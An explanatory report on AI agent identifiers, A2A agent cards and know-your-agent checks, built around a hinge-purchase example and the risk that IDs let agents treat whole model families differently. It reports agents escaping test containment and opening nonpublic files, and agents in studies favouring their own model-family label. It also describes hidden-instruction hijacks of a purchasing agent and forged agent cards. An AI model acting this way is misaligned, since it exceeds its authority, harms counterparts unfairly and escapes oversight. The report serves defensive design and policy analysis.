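# Agent identifiers: accountability for AI agents and the risk of discrimination by identity

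## What is an agent identifier, and why can it also mark a group?

An agent identifier, or agent ID, is an identifier for one AI agent, or for one running instance of it, together with the information linked to it. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision, for example by searching the web, writing to other parties, calling software services and spending money. Companies, standards bodies and governments want agents to carry IDs so that, when an agent does damage, someone can identify which system acted and who is accountable. An ID can also show which group an agent belongs to, such as all agents running on one company's model. Anyone who can see the group, including other agents that bargain with its members, can treat those members differently.

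A furniture maker that needs 20,000 steel hinges might have its purchasing agent negotiate the price, delivery date and penalty for lateness with a hinge manufacturer's sales agent, while no person reads the messages. Each message carries the sender's ID, which contains a unique number, the name of the company that runs the agent, the model it runs on (say, Qwen for the buyer and GPT for the seller) and the limits of the agent's authority.

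The furniture maker is the purchasing agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The *deployer* is the organisation that runs the agent and offers it for use. Here it might be a software firm that sells purchasing agents to hundreds of small manufacturers. Each agent is the other's *counterpart*, the party it deals with. A human sales representative would also be a counterpart if the hinge manufacturer used one instead of an agent. Simpler deals of this kind already happen. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents now compare prices, negotiate terms and complete purchases for people.

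### Three readers of one ID

Suppose the hinges arrive three weeks late, and the manufacturer says it never authorised the date its agent promised. An investigator uses the identifier on the agent's messages to find the deployer, then asks for the logs and the instructions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the same procedure for a regulator who hears that an agent is running financial scams. The regulator matches the identifier in the transactions to the description on file and asks the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. *Accountability* means the ability to trace an act to a responsible party, demand an explanation, stop the agent and impose a remedy.

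The marketplace where the two agents met checks the ID much earlier, when deciding whether to let an agent in. Platforms differ a good deal in which agents they allow. According to Biometric Update's *Indicio*, a report on a vendor's webinar, United Airlines announced on 11 November 2026 that it would block unauthorised third-party agents after unintended purchases and misuse of its loyalty scheme. Delta lets agents book through a customer's own account and holds the customer responsible.

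The model that does the bargaining may also receive the ID. If the ID arrives with the offer, the hinge seller's model has the words "runs on Qwen" in its context while it writes a counter-offer. The early proposals intended something close to this. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) counts other AI instances, along with services and users, among the "primary parties", who receive an ID during an interaction. Auditors and regulators are secondary parties, who get it later or from someone else. Identity details also reach agents unintentionally. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) lists system prompts, agent names and message headers as the usual routes.

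### Where agent IDs came from, and why demand grew

Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers in their present form in January 2024, in the visibility paper, alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. Watermarks already existed for text, images and audio, but they don't cover an agent's actions, such as sending a purchase request to a shop's software. Chan and colleagues left open which outputs should carry the identifier, who should be able to see it, and how precisely it should point to a particular agent. They noted that other agents might need to see identifiers for anyone to spot risks that arise between agents.

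Later the same year, *IDs for AI Systems* tied the identifier to a single instance, roughly one chat session. It recommended only limited experiments, in which agents without an ID would still have access to services. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) added *identity binding*, which authenticates a person or company and links that identity to an agent. They note that the identity need not be published, since an intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action.

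After that, the main change was in what agents could do. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that agents make purchases, send emails and execute code, so investigators need to establish which system caused a harm and under whose authority. It judged the identity schemes then available too new to assess. Incidents in 2026 added urgency. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes two of them. OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a July evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a host for AI models, and an OpenAI agent opened nonpublic files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Both incidents happened in testing, before the systems had customers, so they support IDs for commercial agents only indirectly, and an agent that has escaped its limits may not present an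 ID at all.

Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that a cybersecurity centre at the US standards institute NIST published a concept paper in February 2026 and received around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* summarises a World Bank specialist's assessment of the same gap in government services. The specialist rated existing infrastructure strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at showing on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. Checking that a specific action falls within the agent's authority was still "to be built". The hinge dispute is only about those last two items.

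An ID would not settle the dispute either. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, finds that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, so an investigator could find the right company and still not know what it owes. People also disagree about how much identification accountability needs. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), industry practice treats "no anonymous agents" as a baseline. The paper disputes that premise and points to China's national agent-identity layer as an alternative. After an internet standards meeting in San Francisco, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* the more basic question of why anyone wants to identify agents, and what follows for the people behind them.

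### Attributes that single out and attributes that sort

An *attribute* is one piece of information about an agent, such as its provider, model version, permissions or responsible party. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on decentralised identity for agents, formally distinguishes two sorts of attribute. In a domain, such as a marketplace, with its own agents and attributes, v(a, x) is the value of attribute a for agent x. This value is undefined if the attribute does not apply to the agent or the agent withholds it.

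- An attribute i is an *identifier* if v(i, x) has a value for every agent x in the domain, and v(i, x) ≠ v(i, y) whenever x and y are different agents.
- Any other attribute a is a *partial identifier* if at least one of its values belongs to more than one agent, so that for some value w the set {x : v(a, x) = w} has two or more members.

One example of a partial identifier is the model hash, a short fingerprint computed from a model's weights. Two agents from the same release share the same hash, such as 0x9af4, so it identifies the release but can't distinguish between the agents.

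In the hinge negotiation, the number is an identifier, and the model and the deployer are partial identifiers. The principal is also a partial identifier if the furniture maker runs two purchasing agents. An attribute counts as a partial identifier if agents share even one of its values, regardless of how many agents share it. But the size of the group matters a lot for discrimination. Chan and colleagues note that information attached to an ID can concern one instance, one user, one version of a system or all versions of it, and the group grows at each step. The widest group is all AI agents. The simplest identifier in the 2024 visibility paper shows only that *some* AI agent took part. Under Ramil's definitions, this identifies nobody and only separates agents from humans. NIST's baseline aims also include this separation.

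An *identity tag* is a visible attribute that sorts agents into groups. The seller's price can be written as p(h, s), where h is the two agents' conversation so far and s is whatever the seller's agent can see of the buyer's ID. If s is the model family, then p(h, Qwen) can be higher than p(h, GPT) for the same h. Every Qwen agent then pays the higher price, including those the seller has never met. If s is a fresh random number, no earlier deal or other agent shares it, so the seller's agent can't connect it with anything. Prices might still vary with the number, but they wouldn't vary by group.

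This protection is weak, however, because it ends once someone attaches a record of past deals to the number, or once the seller's agent can look the number up in a registry that lists the model. The number itself may also reveal something, since an identifier can either be random or encode facts about the instance, such as the time it started. The decentralised identifiers in Ramil's paper begin with a prefix such as "did:ethr", which names the registration method. All agents that registered by that method share the prefix, so it can mark them as a group even though each full identifier is unique.

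### Three grounds for treating a counterpart differently

Suppose the hinge seller's agent asks one buyer's agent for a 30% deposit and another for none. Whether that is objectionable depends on the reason.

A seller's agent may judge a purchasing agent by its *individual conduct*, such as having backed out of two orders. To do this, it needs the purchasing agent's identifier and record, but no information about any group. Few people would call this discrimination, and it is much of what advocates of agent IDs hope for, since an agent whose record follows it has a reason to behave.

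The seller's agent may instead rely on a *statistically informative category*. For example, agents on a certain model version may have proved easy to hijack with hidden instructions, so their orders are void more often. Let y be the outcome the seller cares about (such as a void order), r the buyer's own record and g its tag. The tag is informative if P(y | r, g) ≠ P(y | r), that is, if knowing the group improves the forecast after the seller has taken the individual's record into account. Proposals for agent IDs present this as a benefit. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest that a user might want an agent to deal only with agents no stronger than itself, because a stronger one could more easily slip it malicious instructions. They also expect that developers will have a motive to build safeguards if counterparts prefer agents with certified ones. The objection,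 familiar from hiring and lending, is that a well-secured agent is treated worse because others on the same model failed. The harm falls on its principal, who may have chosen that model because it was cheap.

The remaining ground is a *category that carries no relevant information*, where P(y | r, g) = P(y | r) and the price differs anyway. Del Giudice and colleagues found that AI agents can act on such a category. They gave groups of agents joint tasks, such as electing a leader, in which nothing rewarded loyalty to one's own model family. The agents split into factions along family labels in all 24 experiments where the labels were visible, and in none of the 12 without labels. They also followed the labels when the experimenters had shuffled them so that they no longer matched the real models, and when colours replaced the family names. The hinge seller can be tested in a similar way,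 by swapping the tag while keeping the negotiation and the record fixed. If the price changes, the tag matters. This test doesn't show whether the tag is informative, which takes data on how orders from each group turn out.

The answer can also change over time. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), agents in two arbitrarily named groups divided points over ten rounds. When agents lost something by giving points away, the label alone produced about 2 points in 10 of favouritism. Watching each group favour its own added roughly 3.5 to 8 points on eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models, and the effect extended to strangers with the same label. By then the arbitrary label predicted how the agents carrying it would behave, because agents had acted on it. Such a habit can become a *convention*, a pattern that persists because each party does best by following it while others do, and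 can therefore lead to unequal bargains.

How far an agent can be treated according to its conduct depends on what its ID refers to and how long that ID lasts. If an ID belongs to one chat session and the furniture maker starts a new session for every order, each order comes with a new ID that has no record behind it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a harder case. A home assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection and brings in agents from other companies. Months later, the FBI asks about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one whose build number is in the trail. The article separates *thin* identity, which ties each act to a human principal, from *thick* identity, which tells apart the agents themselves as lasting units with coherent goals. Thin identity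 is enough to send the furniture maker's complaint to the right company. The purchasing agent needs thick identity to earn a reputation of its own, and without that reputation the hinge seller has little to judge it by except its group.

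## What do agent IDs and agent cards disclose?

What one agent can learn about another depends on what designers put in the ID and whom they let read it. Three research proposals from 2024 and 2025 set out most of the options. They aim mainly to help people trace, check and stop agents. Companies have meanwhile adopted a simpler document, the *agent card*. It is part of the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, a common format for messages between agents from different firms. The card helps other software find an agent and connect to it, so it leaves out much of what an investigator would want.

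### What the research proposals put in an ID

Chan and colleagues, in *Visibility into AI Agents*, attach the identifier to an agent's outputs. For example, it could be a watermark for an image or an extra header line for a request to a shop's software. Not every output needs an identifier, and they suggest starting with significant acts, such as purchases or requests for computing power above a set amount.

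The identifier can lead to further information, which the paper also calls an agent card. Part of this card describes the underlying system, including its test results, past incidents and components. Another part describes the particular agent: its goal, the tools it can use, its permissions, its lifetime and how easily a human can oversee it. The card can also name the user, the developers, the company that supplies the hardware and any humans with whom the agent has interacted. A full card for the furniture maker's purchasing agent might show that the agent runs on Qwen, works for the furniture maker and may spend up to $30,000. An investigator would want to know all of this. The hinge seller's agent would benefit mostly from knowing the spending limit, because it could raise its price towards that figure.

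In a payment, for example, the identifier could be visible to any combination of the bank, the other party, and the firm that runs the bank's software interface. The paper recommends giving each reader only the access they need to the records behind the identifier. A government might receive only statistics, and an investigator would have to show a compelling need before seeing a user's name.

*IDs for AI Systems* attaches the ID to the instance instead of the output. The implementation it analyses uses identifiers of the form system_identifier:instance_identifier. Every instance of a system shares the first half, and only the second half is unique to the instance. The purchasing agent's identifier might be "qwen-buyer-4:83f1c". By the definitions given earlier, the whole string is an identifier and its first half is a partial identifier, so anyone who can read the string learns which group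 the agent belongs to, even if the ID contains nothing else. Fine-tuning doesn't hide the model family either, because a customised model's new system identifier is linked to the original one.

Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest three attributes for the ID: the system card (the developer's document on what the system can do and how it performed in tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. The system card and incident database cover all instances of the system, so a counterpart that reads them learns how other agents on the same system have behaved but almost nothing about this one. They also propose incident records for single instances, but only once instances last long enough for these to be useful.

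The links between instances are meant to help investigators. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user's agent starts sub-agents with several deployers and has each make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The paper concedes that the police could perhaps find them by tracing internet addresses, though more slowly, and that the scammer could pick deployers that don't issue IDs.

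Services would receive the ID in each request, other instances would receive it with every message, and users could see it by pointing at an icon in the chat window. The paper also allows for *selective disclosure*, in which different readers see different attributes. For example, a user's name might go only to government authorities. However, no format can stop a reader who has the name from passing it on.

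In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the ID still belongs to an instance, but it can also present what other systems have established about the agent. One is identity binding, which may disclose as little as the fact that some real person is responsible. Another is *certification*, in which an auditor, a deployer or the user vouches for a claim about the agent. A certificate might state which tools the agent can use, how much it may do without human approval, or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. Counterparts are meant to check these certificates before dealing with the agent. The paper contrasts agent IDs with login tokens, which each service issues for its own use. A token can't connect an agent's conduct at one shop with its conduct at another, and it doesn't cover dealings between two agents.

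### Who would adopt IDs, and the risks the proposals admit

An agent's ID holder gives up some privacy, so each proposal needs someone with a reason to demand IDs. *Visibility into AI Agents* relies on deployers, who already see everything that goes in and out of their agents, and on banks and other services, which could turn away agents without identifiers. It also suggests that courts or regulators could treat users who comply more leniently if something goes wrong. People who run agents on their own machines would need free tools and an independent certifier. The paper's model for this is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues security certificates to websites.

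*IDs for AI Systems* adds that governments could require IDs for large financial transactions, and big companies could avoid agents that lack them. Services could also slow down requests without an ID. The paper compares the possible spread of IDs to that of HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol. No central body enforced HTTPS, but it became normal after browsers began to warn people about sites without it.

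By 2025 Chan and colleagues were more explicit about the obstacles. An ID is useless until other parties recognise it. A service that deals with both agents and ordinary software can't easily require an ID from every caller, because ordinary programs don't have one. They expect digital platforms to matter most for identity binding, since a customer who hires an agent there will want to know that a person is accountable for the work.

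All three papers discuss risks, but they differ in how much attention they give to unequal treatment. *Visibility into AI Agents* is mainly concerned with surveillance and concentrated power. If an agent handles most of a person's affairs, a record of the agent is close to a record of the person. And if useful services accept only agents from certified deployers, users must go to those deployers even when the agents on offer suit them badly, for instance because the agents work poorly in the user's language. Two of its other points relate to discrimination. Agents could subtly favour their own developers, as large platforms have favoured their own products, and services might reject agents whose underlying system fails a security standard. The paper doesn't discuss a counterpart agent that offers everyone in a group worse terms.

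In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues go furthest, warning that whoever implements IDs may add information about users because it correlates with fraud, and that services may then rank users by it. If a third factor produces the correlation, honest users lose access. They compare this to toxic-language filters that are biased against African American English. They add that even when the information does cause the bad outcome, acting on it "could still be unjustly discriminatory".

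They also expect that agents with IDs may come to deal mainly with each other. Agents without IDs would then be at a severe disadvantage, and users would have to accept IDs along with their risks. Both warnings concern users and agents that lack an ID. The paper does not discuss a seller's model that charges all Qwen agents more, although the first half of the paper's own identifier would make that easy.

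The limitations that *Infrastructure for AI Agents* lists for agent IDs concern attackers, who might steal an ID or use leaked logs to identify valuable agents and plant hidden instructions on the websites they visit. The paper also suggests that certificates could encourage developers to build safeguards, but this works only if the certificates are informative, and a study it cites gives good reason to doubt that they will be. Edelman's 2009 study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, found that sites with the certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. If a hinge seller's agent gave better terms to holders of a certificate like TRUSTe's, it would be giving them to the riskier buyers.

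### The A2A card, field by field

Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now houses the protocol. *A2A Agent Cards*, a page on the web standards reference site specification.website, dates version 1.0 to March 2026. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* reports support from more than 150 organisations and some production use by large companies. The Linux Foundation was promoting its own project, and the figure counts supporters rather than agents with cards.

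The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes a language for "independent, potentially opaque" agents, meaning agents that can work together without seeing each other's internals. The card therefore describes an agent from the outside. Its main fields are these:

- `name` and `description` are free text. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for developers, gives the example "Recipe Agent" and explains that the description helps users and other agents understand the agent's purpose. Two agents can have the same name.
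- `provider` gives the organisation that offers the agent. This field is optional.
- `version` is the release number of the agent, such as 1.0.0. It is separate from the version of the protocol.
- `skills` lists the tasks the agent offers, each with an ID, a name, a description and some tags. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines a skill as something the agent "is likely to succeed at", so a listed skill is no guarantee.
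- `supportedInterfaces` lists the addresses where the agent accepts messages, with the message format and protocol version for each. The publisher puts the preferred one at the top.
- `capabilities`, `defaultInputModes` and `defaultOutputModes` cover technical features, such as whether the agent can stream its answer, and the kinds of data it accepts and returns.
- `securitySchemes` states how a caller must prove its identity, for example with an access token. Despite the name, it gives no information about how well the agent resists attack.
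- `signatures` holds any digital signatures on the card, and is also optional.

The card has no field for the model the agent runs on. Storyteq, a company that documents A2A cards for its own agents, tells developers not to expect fields for tools, permissions or model selection. That documentation covers version 0.3, but version 1.0 has no fields for these either. The hinge seller's card would include the words "runs on GPT" only if someone typed them into the name, the description or a skill.

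The card also discloses information in one direction, because the agent that offers a service publishes it and the agent that wants the service, the *client*, reads it. When the purchasing agent contacts the hinge seller's agent, the buyer's side reads the seller's card, but the buyer may not have a card. In a sample request from the Agentic AI Foundation's guide, the client sends its message with the protocol version and an access token, but no card. The seller's side can learn about the buyer from the token and from whatever the buyer writes. If the seller's agent later contacts one of the furniture maker's agents to chase a payment, the seller's agent becomes the client and reads the other agent's card.

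### How a client finds a card and checks it

A client reads an agent's card before it has any reason to trust the agent. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the manual for an open-source agent framework, explains that an attacker who forges or alters a card could send the client's calls to another server, remove the login requirement, or advertise abilities that the agent doesn't have. Signing the card guards against these attacks.

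1. *The publisher puts the card into canonical form.* It removes the `signatures` field, drops optional extras that hold only default values, and applies a standard called RFC 8785, which sorts the fields, fixes how numbers and text are written and strips out spaces. Call the result C.
2. *The publisher signs.* It writes a short header H that names the signing method and the key. With its private key sk it then computes the signature σ = Sign(sk, b64(H) + "." + b64(C)), where b64 is a standard way to write data as plain characters. H and σ go into the `signatures` field.
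3. *The client fetches the card.* It looks on the agent's domain at the fixed path `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, or asks a registry. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the file had another name until July 2025, so software that follows an older guide looks in the wrong place.
4. *The client checks the signature.* It rebuilds C from the card it received, finds the public key that H names, and tests whether σ matches. H may include an address where the client can download the key.
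5. *The client decides whether it trusts the signer.*

The canonical form matters because a signature covers exact bytes. Common Agent Runtime's *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a software library for A2A, gives the example of the programming languages Rust and Python, whose standard tools write the same fields in different orders. Without an agreed form, the signature check would fail on a genuine card. The check can still fail if the publisher's software drops an empty list and the client's software keeps it.

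Software can't settle the fifth step by itself. An attacker who substitutes a card can sign it with their own key and point H to an address where the client will find that key, and the signature will pass the check. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article from a software vendor, therefore advises clients to keep a policy on which signers to accept and how to handle cancelled keys. It also reports that the specification makes signing optional and recommends that clients verify any signatures they find. In AG2, developers also have to switch on signing and checking, each separately. A client that accepts unsigned cards gets little protection, because an attacker can delete the signature.

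If the hinge seller's card passes every step, the buyer knows that a signer it trusts published this text and that nobody has changed it since, but the text may still be wrong. *IDs for AI Systems* also distinguishes a verifiable ID from an accurate one, using GPT-4 as an example. By April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of the model but had not updated the system card from the original release. A signature also doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave well or that the manufacturer authorised it to promise delivery dates. Because the signature doesn't cover the conversation, the signed card is no evidence either way if the manufacturer later denies that its agent offered 1 March.

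### The fuller card for authenticated callers

A public card can disclose too much, such as the addresses of internal agents or descriptions of sensitive skills. The A2A Project's guide *Agent Discovery* recommends that publishers put these details in a second card, which the server sends only to callers that have proved who they are.

In version 1.0, the request for this card is `GetExtendedAgentCard`, and clients using ordinary web requests find the card at `/extendedAgentCard`. Older documents add "authenticated" to the name. An earlier card layout on Google Cloud's site has a field called `supportsAuthenticatedExtendedCard`, and the project's own guide still uses the term "authenticated extended agent cards".

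After logging in, the client asks for the extended card and uses it in place of the public one. AG2 checks the extended card's signature before making the switch, so that an attacker can't substitute a false card. An extended card may add nothing to the public one. The two are identical at Vectara, which sells AI search and agent software.

This arrangement protects the publisher from strangers, but it does much less to keep information from a counterpart, because the counterpart logs in to negotiate. A buyer's agent with a valid token would get the detailed card, while an investigator without one would get only the public version. This nearly reverses the access rules in the research proposals, which reserve the most sensitive details for authorities. Because the server identifies callers who log in, it could also send them different cards.

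### A sample card for the hinge seller

Harrow Agents, a fictional software firm, runs sales agents for dozens of small manufacturers, including the hinge maker. The table shows a card that Harrow might publish for the hinge maker's agent. The last column is an estimate, because the protocol defines what the card contains but the client's developer chooses which parts the model sees.

| Field | Sample value | Singles out or groups? | In the buyer's model's context? |
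|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | Hinge Sales Agent | Groups, if other agents use the same name | Very likely |
| `description` | Quotes prices and delivery dates for steel hinges | Groups by trade; would group by model if it mentioned one | Very likely |
| `provider` | Harrow Agents | Groups all of Harrow's agents | Possibly |
| `version` | 3.2.0 | Groups agents on the same release | Possibly |
| `skills` | Quote for bulk order; tags "hinges", "wholesale" | Groups agents that offer similar work | Very likely |
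| `supportedInterfaces` | The hinge agent's own address on Harrow's server | Full address singles out the service; the domain groups Harrow's agents | Possibly |
| `capabilities` | Extended card available | Groups | Unlikely |
| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | Plain text | Groups | Unlikely |
| `securitySchemes` | Access token | Groups | Unlikely |
| `signatures` | Key "harrow-2026", followed by the signature | Signature singles out this card; the key groups cards that Harrow signed | Unlikely |

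The estimates follow from what the fields are for. The A2A Project explains that client agents read a card to decide whether the other agent suits a task and how to word the request. Names, descriptions and skills serve that purpose, and a language model can read them directly. Ordinary code can handle addresses, tokens and signatures without showing them to the model. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a trimmed card that keeps the name, description, interfaces, version and skills. It leaves out the provider and signatures, the fields most useful for tracing a company.

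So the parts of the card most likely to reach the buyer's model mostly sort agents into groups. On this sample card, grouping by product is fairly harmless, since a buyer of hinges has good reason to care whether an agent sells hinges. Grouping by provider is riskier. If Harrow's agents have a reputation for missing delivery dates, a buyer's model given that name may negotiate harder with the hinge maker, even if the hinge maker has always delivered on time. The domain in the address can also reveal Harrow, so leaving the optional provider field empty wouldn't reliably hide it.

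Even the full address is less specific than the IDs in the research proposals. It identifies a service, and the agent behind it might hold forty negotiations at once, each with its own history and possibly its own faults, but all forty buyers read the same card. A2A does give each task its own ID, which a client can use to look up the task, according to the list of operations in the Agentic AI Foundation's guide. An investigator with the task ID could ask Harrow for the conversation in which the agent promised the delivery date, if Harrow has kept it.

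The card is less useful for identifying who must answer for that promise. It has no standard field for the principal, so the hinge maker does not appear on the sample. It also lacks fields for the limits of the agent's authority, its past incidents, a contact who can stop it and the party that would pay for a loss. The 2024 agent card would have included some of these. The provider is the organisation that offers the agent, and may not be the one that is liable. A2A does allow *extensions*, declared additions to the protocol, and Harrow could use one to name its client, but a buyer's software could use it only if it supported the same extension. Without one, the furniture maker would have to ask Harrow which manufacturer its agent was selling for.

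## What do know-your-agent schemes require, and what happens to agents that declare themselves?

In a *know-your-agent* (KYA) scheme, a business checks who runs an agent and what the agent may do before dealing with it. With such a check, the furniture maker could have learned before ordering which manufacturer Harrow's agent was selling for, rather than only after the hinges came late. Consultants, standards bodies and identity-checking companies all use the term in slightly different ways, and very little of what they propose is law.

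### What KYA takes from banking

Know-your-agent schemes take their name from *know your customer* (KYC) rules, which require banks to establish who their customers are. In the United States, a bank opening an account for a person must collect their name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify their identity. If the customer is a company, the bank must generally also find out which people own or control it. Banks then monitor accounts for activity that doesn't fit the customer, and regulators can fine a bank that neglects any of these duties.

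KYA keeps the principle that a business should know who stands behind a transaction. But a purchasing agent may exist for one afternoon and acts for somebody else, whereas a bank customer usually stays for years and acts on their own behalf, so checking the agent only once, at the start, would miss a lot. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for senior managers by a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, recommends that a service run its checks on every request that matters. Loosemore also stresses that KYA is not a way to detect agents or a product that a company can buy.

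The bigger difference is that the law requires banks to carry out KYC checks, whereas a hinge manufacturer that sells to an unchecked agent mostly takes a commercial risk and can decide for itself how much checking that risk justifies.

### Law, guidance and drafts

The clearest related binding rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, though it concerns disclosure rather than checking. A company that provides an AI system meant to interact directly with people must design it so that, by the start of the first interaction, those people learn they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person, or to systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. Under the Act's timetable, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

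If a human sales representative answered for the hinge manufacturer, the purchasing agent's provider would probably have to make sure the representative knew they were dealing with an AI. The duty wouldn't arise if an agent answered, because it protects people and no person would be reading the messages. Even where the duty applies, the provider doesn't have to reveal the deployer, the principal or the model. Disclosure under Article 50 therefore shows only that the agent is an AI, and doesn't tell an investigator which company to contact. Personhood credentials serve the opposite purpose of proving that a person is present.

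China has gone further on identity, but with less legal force. Its series on agent interconnection, GB/Z 185-2026, covers identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what agents can do, and how agents find each other, interact and call tools. The "Z" marks guiding technical documents, which companies may follow but don't have to. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, from a European standards project based in China, lists weak traceability and identity management among the problems Chinese officials want the series to solve. According to Science and Technology Daily's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026), three central agencies called in May 2026 for stronger efforts to put key standards such as the agent interconnection protocols into practice. More than 30 organisations, including Huawei and Tsinghua University, helped to write the series.

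Lin and Zhang (2026) report in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* that organisers at a conference in Beijing issued more than 2,000 unique, traceable identification codes to agents in key industries. China also plans English, Russian and Arabic versions of the standards. Like other unique identifiers, these codes could still show which group an agent belongs to, through what they encode or what a registry lists beside them.

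In the United States, NIST's concept paper of February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is a request for advice. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask what information an agent's identity must contain, whether that identity should last or expire with each task, and how an agent can prove that it has authority for a specific action. They also ask how to tie an agent's identity to a human's and how to keep logs that nobody can alter. Most of the building blocks they are considering are existing standards, such as OAuth, which lets a person give software limited access to an account without handing over the password.

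Booth and colleagues want to start with agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation controls both the agents and the systems they use. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. To the hinge manufacturer, the furniture maker's agent is one of these external agents, so even a finished guide from this first project might not help with the hinge deal.

The project is still at an early stage. The centre has released a summary of the comments it received and now takes further comments on a rolling basis, according to the project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). A draft project description is still listed among the later steps. The end product would be a practice guide with worked examples, which companies could use or ignore.

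KYA-OS, short for Know Your Agent Operating System, comes from industry. Despite the name, it is a specification for identity and delegation. Vouched, a company that sells identity verification, donated it in March 2026 to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, where a task force is refining it and building prototypes. The foundation renamed it because the earlier name, MCP-I, tied it to the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to tools and data. Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* sets out three levels of conformance:

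- Level 1 works with the login tokens and identifiers that companies already use.
- Level 2 adds decentralised identifiers, credentials that state what a principal has delegated to the agent, and a way to revoke them.
- Level 3 adds management of an agent's identity over its whole life and audit records that nobody can change.

The foundation also reports early demonstrations in which verified agents completed purchases and the merchant could check which agent was acting, who the human buyer was and whether the buyer had given permission. The source is a press release from two organisations with an interest in adoption, and it gives no usage figures. The demonstrations also show how easily a scheme can collect more than it needs, since a shop that has received payment and a valid permission doesn't always need to know who the buyer is.

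Biometric Update reports that in July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, launched a focus group on trust and identity for humans and agents, with the backing of 54 governments. The union's security-standards group went from eight work items on AI agents to 25 within a year. These bodies can define how to authenticate an agent and what evidence it must leave behind, but not who has to comply or what happens to those who don't. Know-your-agent schemes will therefore stay voluntary in most places until governments pass laws.

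### One order, three checks

Loosemore's briefing gives the simplest account of what a check would involve. He writes mainly about agents that act for individual people but thinks much of what he says also applies between businesses. Suppose the purchasing agent has agreed to buy 20,000 hinges at $1.20 each. It sends an order for $24,000 to the hinge manufacturer's ordering system, which checks three things.

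1. *Who sent this?* The system checks the deployer's digital signature. If the signature is missing or wrong, the system refuses the order. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with the deployer's key. It doesn't show that the furniture maker wants any hinges.
2. *What did the person allow?* The order arrives with a permission from the furniture maker that states what the agent may do, how much it may spend and until when. This one might read "steel hinges, up to $30,000, until 31 January". The system checks that the permission covers this exact order and that the furniture maker hasn't cancelled it.
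3. *What are the service's own limits?* The hinge manufacturer might accept orders from new customers automatically up to $20,000. This order is larger, so the system sends a message to the furniture maker's purchasing manager to ask whether she is sure.

If she confirms, the system accepts the order and sends the furniture maker a receipt, which the maker can use to see and challenge what its agent did. If any check fails, the system refuses and tells the agent why.

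An order goes through only if its signature is valid, the principal has allowed it, and it falls within the service's own limits. This protects both companies if an attacker hijacks the agent. Suppose a hidden instruction on a website makes the agent order 200,000 hinges. The signature is genuine, since the deployer really does run this agent, but the order costs $240,000 and falls outside what the principal has allowed. A cleverer attacker would order 20,000 hinges and change the delivery address. If the permission doesn't restrict addresses, it covers that order, and only the confirmation message might reveal the change.

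The table lists what each check needs, with some details filled in for this order.

| Check | From the buyer's side | From the service itself |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent this? | Deployer's name and signature; an ID for the particular agent | The deployer's public key; a rule on which deployers to accept |
| What did the person allow? | Who gave the permission; permitted actions; spending cap; expiry date; whether it has been cancelled | The details of the order |
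| What are the service's own limits? | A way to reach the principal for confirmation | Caps; permitted actions; record of earlier orders |

The table doesn't include the model family. A seller can establish who sent an order and whether the buyer authorised it without learning that the agent runs on Qwen. But two of the attributes in the table can do harm. A seller that accepts only well-known deployers shuts out the customers of small ones, regardless of how those customers behave. And the spending cap, which only the ordering system needs, could reach the model that negotiates the price.

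Software can verify a signature with tools that have existed for decades. Loosemore considers the permission check the new problem, because someone has to turn a plain-English instruction into limits that another organisation can test. Early payment schemes combine a signed instruction, a tightly restricted means of payment and a record. He takes these schemes as evidence that the approach can work for purchases, but he doesn't know whether it will carry over to benefits, housing or health.

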